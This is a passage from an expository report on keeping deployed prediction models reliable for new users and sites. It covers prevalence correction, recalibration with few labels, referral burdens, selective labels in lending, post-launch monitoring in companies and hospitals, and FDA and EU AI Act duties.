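If nurses can handle 50 alerts a day, a hospital can use the model's scores alone to set a threshold that produces that many. A threshold that catches 90% of sepsis cases is harder to set, because the hospital needs newcomers known to have had sepsis. If a threshold catches 45 of 50 such patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 79% to 96%. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital would need to label about 2,500 newcomers to find those 50.

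Scores can also be realigned without labels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a breast cancer model on mammograms from three makes of scanner that were new to it. The model still ranked the images well, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Their method replaces each new score with the score at the same percentile on the old scanner. If 97% of images from the old scanner scored below 0.5 and 97% from the new one score below 0.8, a new score of 0.8 becomes 0.5.

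About 250 unlabelled patients were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. On one scanner, the sum of the two minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one, rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two scanners it barely changed, so there the method mostly replaced one type of error with the other.

The method assumes that cancer is about as common among the new patients as among the old. Suppose 2% of the old patients have cancer and the threshold flags 3% of all old patients, but 7% of patients at a new clinic have cancer. After realignment, the model would again flag 3% of patients, so it would miss more than half of the cancers even if it ranked patients perfectly. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic realignment when the cause of a shift is unknown.

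### Correcting for a new prevalence

A team can correct for prevalence shift with the same odds calculation as in the earlier sepsis example:

new odds = predicted odds × (new outcome odds / old outcome odds)

Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% risk of having a disease. The model was built where 2% of patients had the disease, but 7% of the newcomers have it.

- The predicted odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
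- The outcome odds rise from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.07/0.93 = 0.0753, a factor of 3.69.
- The new odds are 0.111 × 3.69 = 0.41, which is a risk of 0.41/1.41, or about 29%.

A hospital may know the new prevalence from its own records. If not, it has to estimate it by labeling a random sample of patients. If 35 of 500 have the disease, the 95% interval for the prevalence is 5.1% to 9.6%, so the corrected risk could be anywhere from 23% to 37%.

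A team can also estimate the new prevalence without labels. It takes the average predicted risk among newcomers as a first estimate, corrects every prediction to match, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests this method on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the user. Under simulated changes in class frequencies, the correction lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets on which Jev was worst calibrated, but had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibrating with labels reduced the error much further.

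### The right formula for the wrong shift

The prevalence correction makes predictions worse when the outcome has become more common for another reason. Suppose the model is well calibrated at every age, and 7% of newcomers have the disease only because more of them are old, which is an example of covariate shift. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% still has a true risk of 10%, because the model has already taken age into account. The correction would count age twice and raise the prediction to 29%.

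*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes a similar point about weather. Today's atmospheric conditions cause tomorrow's rain, so it makes no sense to assume that rain has become more frequent while the conditions that precede it have stayed the same. The assumption suits diseases much better, because a disease causes its symptoms.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence when the inputs have changed can drastically worsen calibration. They did not measure this harm, but they built a test to help teams avoid it. The test estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the old images to match, and compares old and new images again. It reports prevalence shift if the difference disappears and covariate shift if it remains. In the second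 case, a further comparison of the model's outputs shows whether the prevalence changed too.

With 500 images, or 250 examinations of four images each, the test correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. It identified 75% of cases in which both the sex ratio and the prevalence had changed. The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing data. The test uses no labels from newcomers and has no category for concept shift, so it could give a misleading answer if the same image now had a different correct label.

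The prevalence correction sometimes does not help. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tests models that classify the risk of mass shootings. On one data source, a model found none of the cases in the highest risk class, even after the researchers corrected it with the true class frequencies. The inputs had also changed, and rescaling the probabilities could not restore a signal that the model no longer detected.

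A correction can fail even when the right answers have not changed, because the reweighting may have been inaccurate or the old data may have lacked similar cases. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, therefore tests each type of shift as a separate hypothesis.

### How many local labels does recalibration need?

With some labels, a team can recalibrate without assuming pure prevalence shift. Logistic recalibration fits two numbers, a and b:

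corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Changing a raises or lowers every risk, and changing b makes the risks more or less extreme. The prevalence correction above is the special case in which b is 1 and a is ln 3.69, or about 1.31. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change how patients rank by predicted risk, so it cannot improve a poor AUROC.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared pretrained models with logistic regression on clinical data. In two comparisons, the outcome was much more or much less common in the new population. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed risk before and after recalibration on 500 local patients.

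| Outcome | Rate in old population | Rate in new population | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap after (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or dependency after a stroke | 80% | 55% | 20–22 | 1.4–2.3 |
| Sepsis | 4.9% | 19% | 12–14 | 2.5–3.3 |

Recalibrating on 100 patients helped less, and it did harm in simulations without any shift. The average gap for one model developed on 500 patients grew from 1.5 to 3.5 points after recalibration on 100 more. For most models developed on 3,000 patients from the target population, recalibrating on even 500 local patients widened the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

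Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, had more success with few labels. Their model estimated the risk of death in hospital, a task it was not trained on, with an average calibration error of 0.286. Recalibration on 50 to 200 labelled patients reduced this to 0.007. The two results are compatible because fitting a and b to a small sample adds some error. The added error hardly matters when the risks are off by nearly 30 points, but it can more than double an error of 1.5 points.

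The number of positive cases in a labelled sample can matter more than the sample's size. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) took models that detect emotions in text and recalibrated them for new datasets. On one dataset, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set. Another dataset needed more because its emotions were rare and small random samples often contained no positive cases, but 25 labels were nearly enough when they were chosen to include both classes. If an outcome occurs in 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no positives. On a third dataset, extra labels barely helped, which suggests that most of the remaining error was not a calibration problem.

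### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An operator can set a minimum confidence and send every case below it to a person. In an example from Iqbal and colleagues, a bank's model sorts customer messages by purpose, and staff handle any message the model classifies with less than 90% confidence. The bank chose this minimum when one in ten messages was a complaint, but after a service outage, four in ten are complaints.

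The researchers simulated 50 moderate changes of this kind on each of five datasets and compared Jev with a smaller language model they had fine-tuned for each task. Among answers above the confidence limit, Jev's excess error grew significantly more than the smaller model's only on financial sentiment, where the difference was 2.5 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, the difference between the models was at most one percentage point on any dataset. But the simulations changed only how often each type of message occurred, and real newcomers may also word their messages differently. The study also did not compare how often the models would refer different groups of customers.

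That comparison matters because abstention can burden newcomers more than incumbents. Suppose the model refers 10% of incumbents' messages and 40% of newcomers'. If newcomers send 5% of messages, the overall referral rate is 11.5%. That rate looks normal, but newcomers wait for a person four times as often as incumbents do. A bank can measure this gap without labels because it knows which messages it referred.

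A high referral rate for newcomers isn't necessarily unfair, since the model may be less reliable for them. A low rate can be worse. For example, a spam filter may be so confident that the newsletters a new user wants are spam that it refers none of them to staff. Checking for this requires labels for newcomers' messages that the filter didn't refer, since staff only label the ones where its confidence was low.

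### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on newcomers' data, so it can teach the model new correct answers as well as new inputs. With very few examples, it may make the model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a model trained on hospital ultrasound images to a cheap handheld probe. The unmodified model differed from the hospital's recorded measurements by an average of 17.06 mm. Fine-tuning on two images made it significantly worse. With four or more images, the error fell steadily as the training set grew, but the fine-tuned model was not significantly better than the original at any size.

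One reason was that the test had only 18 patients. Another was that the labels the model learned from, which were tracings of the head, differed from the hospital record by 10.44 mm on average. Even a model that reproduced the tracings perfectly could have reduced the error by only about 6.6 mm, and the best fine-tuned version achieved about a fifth of that reduction.

The number of labels needed also varies widely with the task. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels their smaller model needed before it became more accurate than Jev, which had no training on the tasks. The smaller model needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of requests to a digital assistant. On another set of requests, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with all the training data. A larger model with a small trainable add-on needed at most 2,500 labels to overtake Jev on every dataset,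 though its lead on the second set of requests was marginal. Epic recommends using far more encounters than this to fine-tune its sepsis model.

Retraining on everyone gives a team a single model to maintain. It fills gaps in the reference data, as with the languages and AI agents described earlier, but newcomers still count for only a small part of an average. A retrained spam filter would therefore still block newsletters that only a few users want, unless its inputs identify those users.

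### What happens if nobody acts?

Users who get poor results may leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group with a simple equation:

next period's users = current users × retention rate + arrivals

A group's retention rate falls as its error rate rises. Suppose each group gains 10 users per period and loses a share of its users equal to its error rate. A group stops growing when departures equal arrivals. With an error rate of 10%, this happens at 100 users, because 10% of 100 is 10. With an error rate of 30%, it happens at about 33.

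The second group then makes up half of the arrivals but only a quarter of the users. If every user contributes equally to the next training set, the group also supplies only a quarter of the data. If the retrained model has an error of 8% on the larger group and 35% on the smaller one, the groups settle at 125 and 29 users, and the smaller group's share falls to 19%.

The overall error rate hides this process because it falls as many of the people the model serves badly leave, even though the model has not changed. The average error is 20% when each group has 10 users and 15% when the groups have 100 and 33.

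Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a case in which two groups started with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. The best classifier for one group was right only half the time on the other. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The researchers prevented this with a training method that ignores cases with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. It kept accuracy at about 80% without any record of who belonged to which group. However, mislabelled or malicious data also produce large errors, so the method can give them the extra weight meant for a badly served minority.

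Such a spiral does not always occur. In the example with 10 arrivals per period, neither group can fall below 10 users, and if the errors stay fixed, the final group sizes do too. Hashimoto and colleagues show that an equal balance becomes unstable when improving the model for one group harms the other enough and users react strongly to errors. The same trade-off appears in a later theoretical paper, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), where the best single threshold for two groups depends on the ratio of their sizes. As one group shrinks, that threshold moves towards the one that suits the other group.

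There is less evidence that people actually behave this way. Hashimoto and colleagues collected 1,000 responses from online workers who copied tweets in African American or Standard American English with the help of an autocomplete system. From their answers, the researchers estimated that the alternative training method would raise retention from 70% to 85% in the African American English group and lower it slightly in the other. But the workers only said whether they would keep using the system, and the dialect they were assigned might not have been their own. The researchers then simulated the effect over time.

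The workers' comments also suggest that people cared more about the completion of slang than of common words, so retention may depend on which errors a model makes as well as how many. It also depends on whether users have an alternative. A chatbot user can switch in a minute, but a patient usually cannot leave a hospital over a sepsis model that performs badly.

### First-time borrowers and missing labels

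Newcomers can also be missing from the next training set because the model rejected them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 10%. Its model was trained on people with a credit history and predicts a 15% risk for first-time borrowers, when only 8% of them would default. The bank refuses them all, so it never finds out that most would have repaid, and retraining cannot correct the mistake.

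The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the model had given these borrowers a risk of 5%, the bank would have lent to them and noticed the extra defaults. Errors that exclude newcomers can therefore last much longer than errors that admit them.

If the bank lends only to first-time borrowers with a wealthy guarantor, it will get some labels, but from unusually safe customers. A fairer test is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. If 16 of 200 such borrowers default, the 95% interval for the default rate is 5.0% to 12.6%. This rules out the model's estimate of 15% but does not show that the rate is below the bank's limit of 10%. With 80 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, the interval would be 6.5% to 9.8%, with its upper end just under the limit. The bank has to accept the losses from those defaults to get this information, and the borrowers who default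 may suffer too.

### When an update harms incumbents

A model updated for newcomers can lose some of what it had learned about earlier users, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues point out that in medicine this also harms future patients who resemble the earlier ones, and that rare conditions and small subgroups are at risk. The precautions they list include mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model, and keeping important parts of it fixed.

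Recalibration can involve a similar trade-off. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight image tasks. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on images like those in the training data. However, combining the predictions of several models improved calibration on both.

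When newcomers are few, even slight harm to incumbents can outweigh a large improvement for newcomers. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of 10,000 cases, and an update cuts their error rate from 30% to 20%. This prevents 10 mistakes. If the incumbents' error rate rises from 5% to 5.2%, the update also causes about 20 new ones. Total mistakes fall only if the incumbents' error rate rises by less than about 0.1 percentage points. A team may still accept a few more mistakes for a fairer distribution, but it can make that choice only if it measures the error rate in both groups.

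Separate settings can avoid the conflict. The realignment method for mammograms works on each scanner separately, so installing a new scanner does not change the scores of patients examined on the old one. A separate threshold or calibration for newcomers protects incumbents in the same way, as long as the team records who is new and decides when a newcomer should move to the standard settings.

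## Who watches for newcomers in practice, and what do regulators require?

Some companies track how well their models work for different groups of users, though they do much of this by hand. In hospitals, often no one is responsible for monitoring a model.

### How companies follow their models

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described real incidents and how they had investigated them.

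In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it classed as positive. In four, they split their figures by group, such as country, customer cohort or product category. These teams could have looked at new customers separately, but the study does not report how many did.

Splitting the figures by group helped one team trace a fault. Its model had begun to raise too many false alarms in some groups and miss too many cases in others. Because every group had changed, the team suspected an internal problem, and the cause was an outage in a system that supplied data. Similarly, if results for incumbents and newcomers worsen together, the newcomers are probably not the cause.

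Another team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive. A jump to 20% would mean that something was wrong with either the population or the model, but the team could not tell which from the figure alone. To explain such changes, teams often asked business analysts, who knew about marketing campaigns or supply problems. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant. Explaining an alert this way depends on finding the right person. One team had retrained its model during a temporary event, and performance fell when the event ended. A team therefore needs to know whether newcomers are likely to stay before it retrains on them.

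The researchers did not inspect any dashboards or alerts, so the results are based on what participants said. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, which may have attracted people unusually interested in monitoring.

### Writing down what the analysts know

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies to develop a framework for recording the context of a change. In their example, a website logs fewer page visits from younger users. The same alert could be set off by a campaign aimed at older shoppers, which needs no action; a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining; or a fault in the data, which needs repair.

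The framework classifies each piece of context by the part of the system it concerns, the aspect it describes and the form in which it is recorded. For example, the fact that a hospital joined on 3 March concerns the model's environment and describes its current state. A monitor could automatically match the date to an alert if it were recorded in a database, but a date mentioned in a chat message helps only people who remember it. None of the teams in the focus groups used the more elaborate methods from this literature, such as causal diagrams of their data, in production.

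Commercial tools may not fill the gap. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers a different set of 94 sources, including 37 academic ones and 39 websites for monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. Methods for finding problems in subgroups get less attention than simple thresholds and comparisons of whole distributions. A team that buys a monitor therefore has little evidence that it will detect when newcomers are poorly served. Thirty sources also mention unclear responsibilities, isolated teams or missing skills, and ten offer some help with these problems.

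### A responsibility vacuum in hospitals

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI: ten specialists in clinical data systems, five experts in law or ethics, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all discussed how models get worse after launch. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them, even at large academic institutions.

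Participants tended to think that monitoring was someone else's job. One computer scientist said monitoring was not a machine learning researcher's role, and that hospital IT teams already had too much old software to look after. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to taking every soccer player off the field except the goalkeeper.

As a result, people often discovered failures by chance. One participant had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed. Another imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women, which several nurses might each see fail once, months apart, without anyone connecting the cases.

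Owens and colleagues argue that institutions also have a reason not to look for problems, because they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. The people interviewed knew about the problems and gave them low priority, but the interviews do not show that fear of liability was the reason. The sample is also too small to show how common the vacuum is. All the participants did some academic research, so hospitals without such staff may well do even less monitoring.

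### When the hospital is the newcomer

The lack of an owner matters most when a hospital has just adopted a model. Staff at an established site may notice that alerts have become less useful, but staff at a new site have no earlier results to compare with, so they may accept a high rate of false alarms as normal.

The vendor can compare the hospital's scores with those of other customers, but it may not know which patients turned out to be ill. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the new hospital's outcomes with results from elsewhere.

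A legal expert in Owens and colleagues' study gave the example of a model that developers monitor at a large academic health system but not at a community care centre in southern Idaho. If it fails in Idaho, the expert said, "we're not gonna notice." Such places are also more likely to be newcomers. Earlier research cited in the study examined five years of papers about diagnostic AI and found that 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York and that 34 states contributed none.

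One participant proposed copying the US rules for hospital laboratories. A laboratory has to validate a test locally even if the FDA has approved it, and a named director is responsible for this. Under a similar rule for AI, a new hospital would have someone in charge of checking the model from the first day.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer that expects to update an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current final guidance, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each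 one.

Such a plan could cover retraining a model on newcomers' data. But it deals with changes to the device, and when a hospital starts using an existing device, only the users change. A new hospital would therefore not trigger the plan by itself.

The guidance also does not oblige manufacturers to report results separately for new sites or groups, because it is not binding. The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains that "should" in FDA guidance means recommended but not required. That edition describes methods that keep a device safe and effective "across the intended use populations", a broad aim that does not by itself call for separate results.

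The FDA's work on performance after launch is less advanced. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) asked the public which measures, data and warning signs they use. The document names changes in patient demographics as one cause of declining performance, but it does not ask for results by site or patient group. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the document sets no policy.

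In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It aims to finalise the guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after launch. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

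A more practical project began in late 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has hired ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to build a national system for monitoring AI in hospitals. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, and public dashboards will follow later. How much the system shows about newcomers will depend on which hospitals join and whether it reports their results separately. Hospitals with nobody to monitor their models may be the least likely to volunteer.

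### The EU's duty to monitor

The European Union's AI Act also applies outside medicine. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Under Article 72 of the text adopted in 2024, the provider of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include customers' AI agents. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions.

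This is a legal duty, unlike the FDA's guidance, but Article 72 does not specifically require separate results for new sites or groups. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to document accuracy for the groups they intend the system to be used on, but these might not include a group that nobody expected.

Under the original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the start date cannot be determined from the 2024 text alone.

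### A record of arrivals

A monitor can identify newcomers only if the system stores the necessary facts with each prediction. The table lists the most useful ones.

| Record | Example | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Date of entry, for both person and institution | Patient since 2019, hospital since March 2026 | New patients and existing patients at a new hospital |
| Site, equipment and file format | Hospital C, PNG images | Different patients and differently prepared data |
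| Language and script of each request | Hindi in Latin letters | A new language and a familiar one in a new script |
| Agent status | Signed, declared without a signature, or undeclared | Declared agents and visitors who could be people or agents |
| Model version and threshold | Version 4, alert at 25 | A change in users and a change in the product |
| Labelled sample from each cohort | 25 cases, six errors | Newcomers who are merely different and newcomers whom the model serves badly |

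A team could use these records as follows:

1. Note when the reference data end, so that later entry dates mark newcomers. After retraining, move this date forward only for groups that the new data contain.
2. Count newcomers by month of entry, site, language and agent status.
3. Compare their scores, alerts and referrals with those of incumbents. This requires no labels.
4. Pick cases at random from each group and have people label them, using the same definition of a correct answer as in the reference data.
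5. Record events that could explain a change, such as a new laboratory test or the launch of an AI agent.

Examining every combination would take too many labels. Twelve months of entry, ten sites, five languages and three kinds of agent status make 1,800 combinations, and 25 labels for each would come to 45,000.

Checking each characteristic separately leaves only 30 groups. If the team investigates any group with at least six errors in 25 cases, it has about an 81% chance of detecting an error rate of 30%. If the true rate is 5% everywhere, the chance of a false alarm in any of the 30 groups is below 5%. Each case counts towards four groups, so 300 labels could be enough if the cases are spread evenly. But checking characteristics separately could miss a problem that affects only Hindi speakers at one hospital.

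### The cost to privacy

A combination of these details can identify someone. If 200 people join a site in one month and 1% of them speak Fijian, a report on that group describes two people. The team could protect them by using broader categories or leaving out small groups, but this might hide the newcomers it wants to check.

A hospital can reduce the privacy risk by keeping the individual records and sending the vendor only totals, such as six errors in 25 cases. For agents, monitoring requires knowing whether a visitor has declared itself an agent, but not who owns it. Labelling also intrudes on privacy, because somebody has to read a patient's record or a user's messages.

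Ten sources reviewed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* mention problems with privacy or data governance, and six address them, mainly with access controls and logs. According to the review, detecting shifts without exposing individual records is an open problem.

### Who pays for the labels?

Computing costs are easier to reduce than the need for expert time. In the same review, eight sources report problems with the cost of monitoring, and 14 offer ways to reduce it, such as checking only a sample of cases.

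If a clinician needs ten minutes to label a record, 25 records take about four hours. That is little work for a hospital, but so few records can show only whether the overall error rate is very high. Finding enough sepsis patients to set a reliable threshold can require labelling about 2,500 records, which would take more than 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work.

This burden is heaviest for small hospitals. At Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, 2,500 records make up, on average, nearly half of all encounters over five and a half months. The same number would be a much smaller share at a large hospital.

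Hospitals also have trouble keeping staff who can do this work. A participant in Owens and colleagues' study described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs. Another suggested creating a well-paid role for maintaining models, but did not say who should fund it.

Vendors should arguably share the cost of labeling cases, since labels from one hospital can help them improve the model for others. Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring but does not specify who pays hospital staff to label cases. A purchase contract could settle this before launch and name the person at the hospital who can switch the model off.
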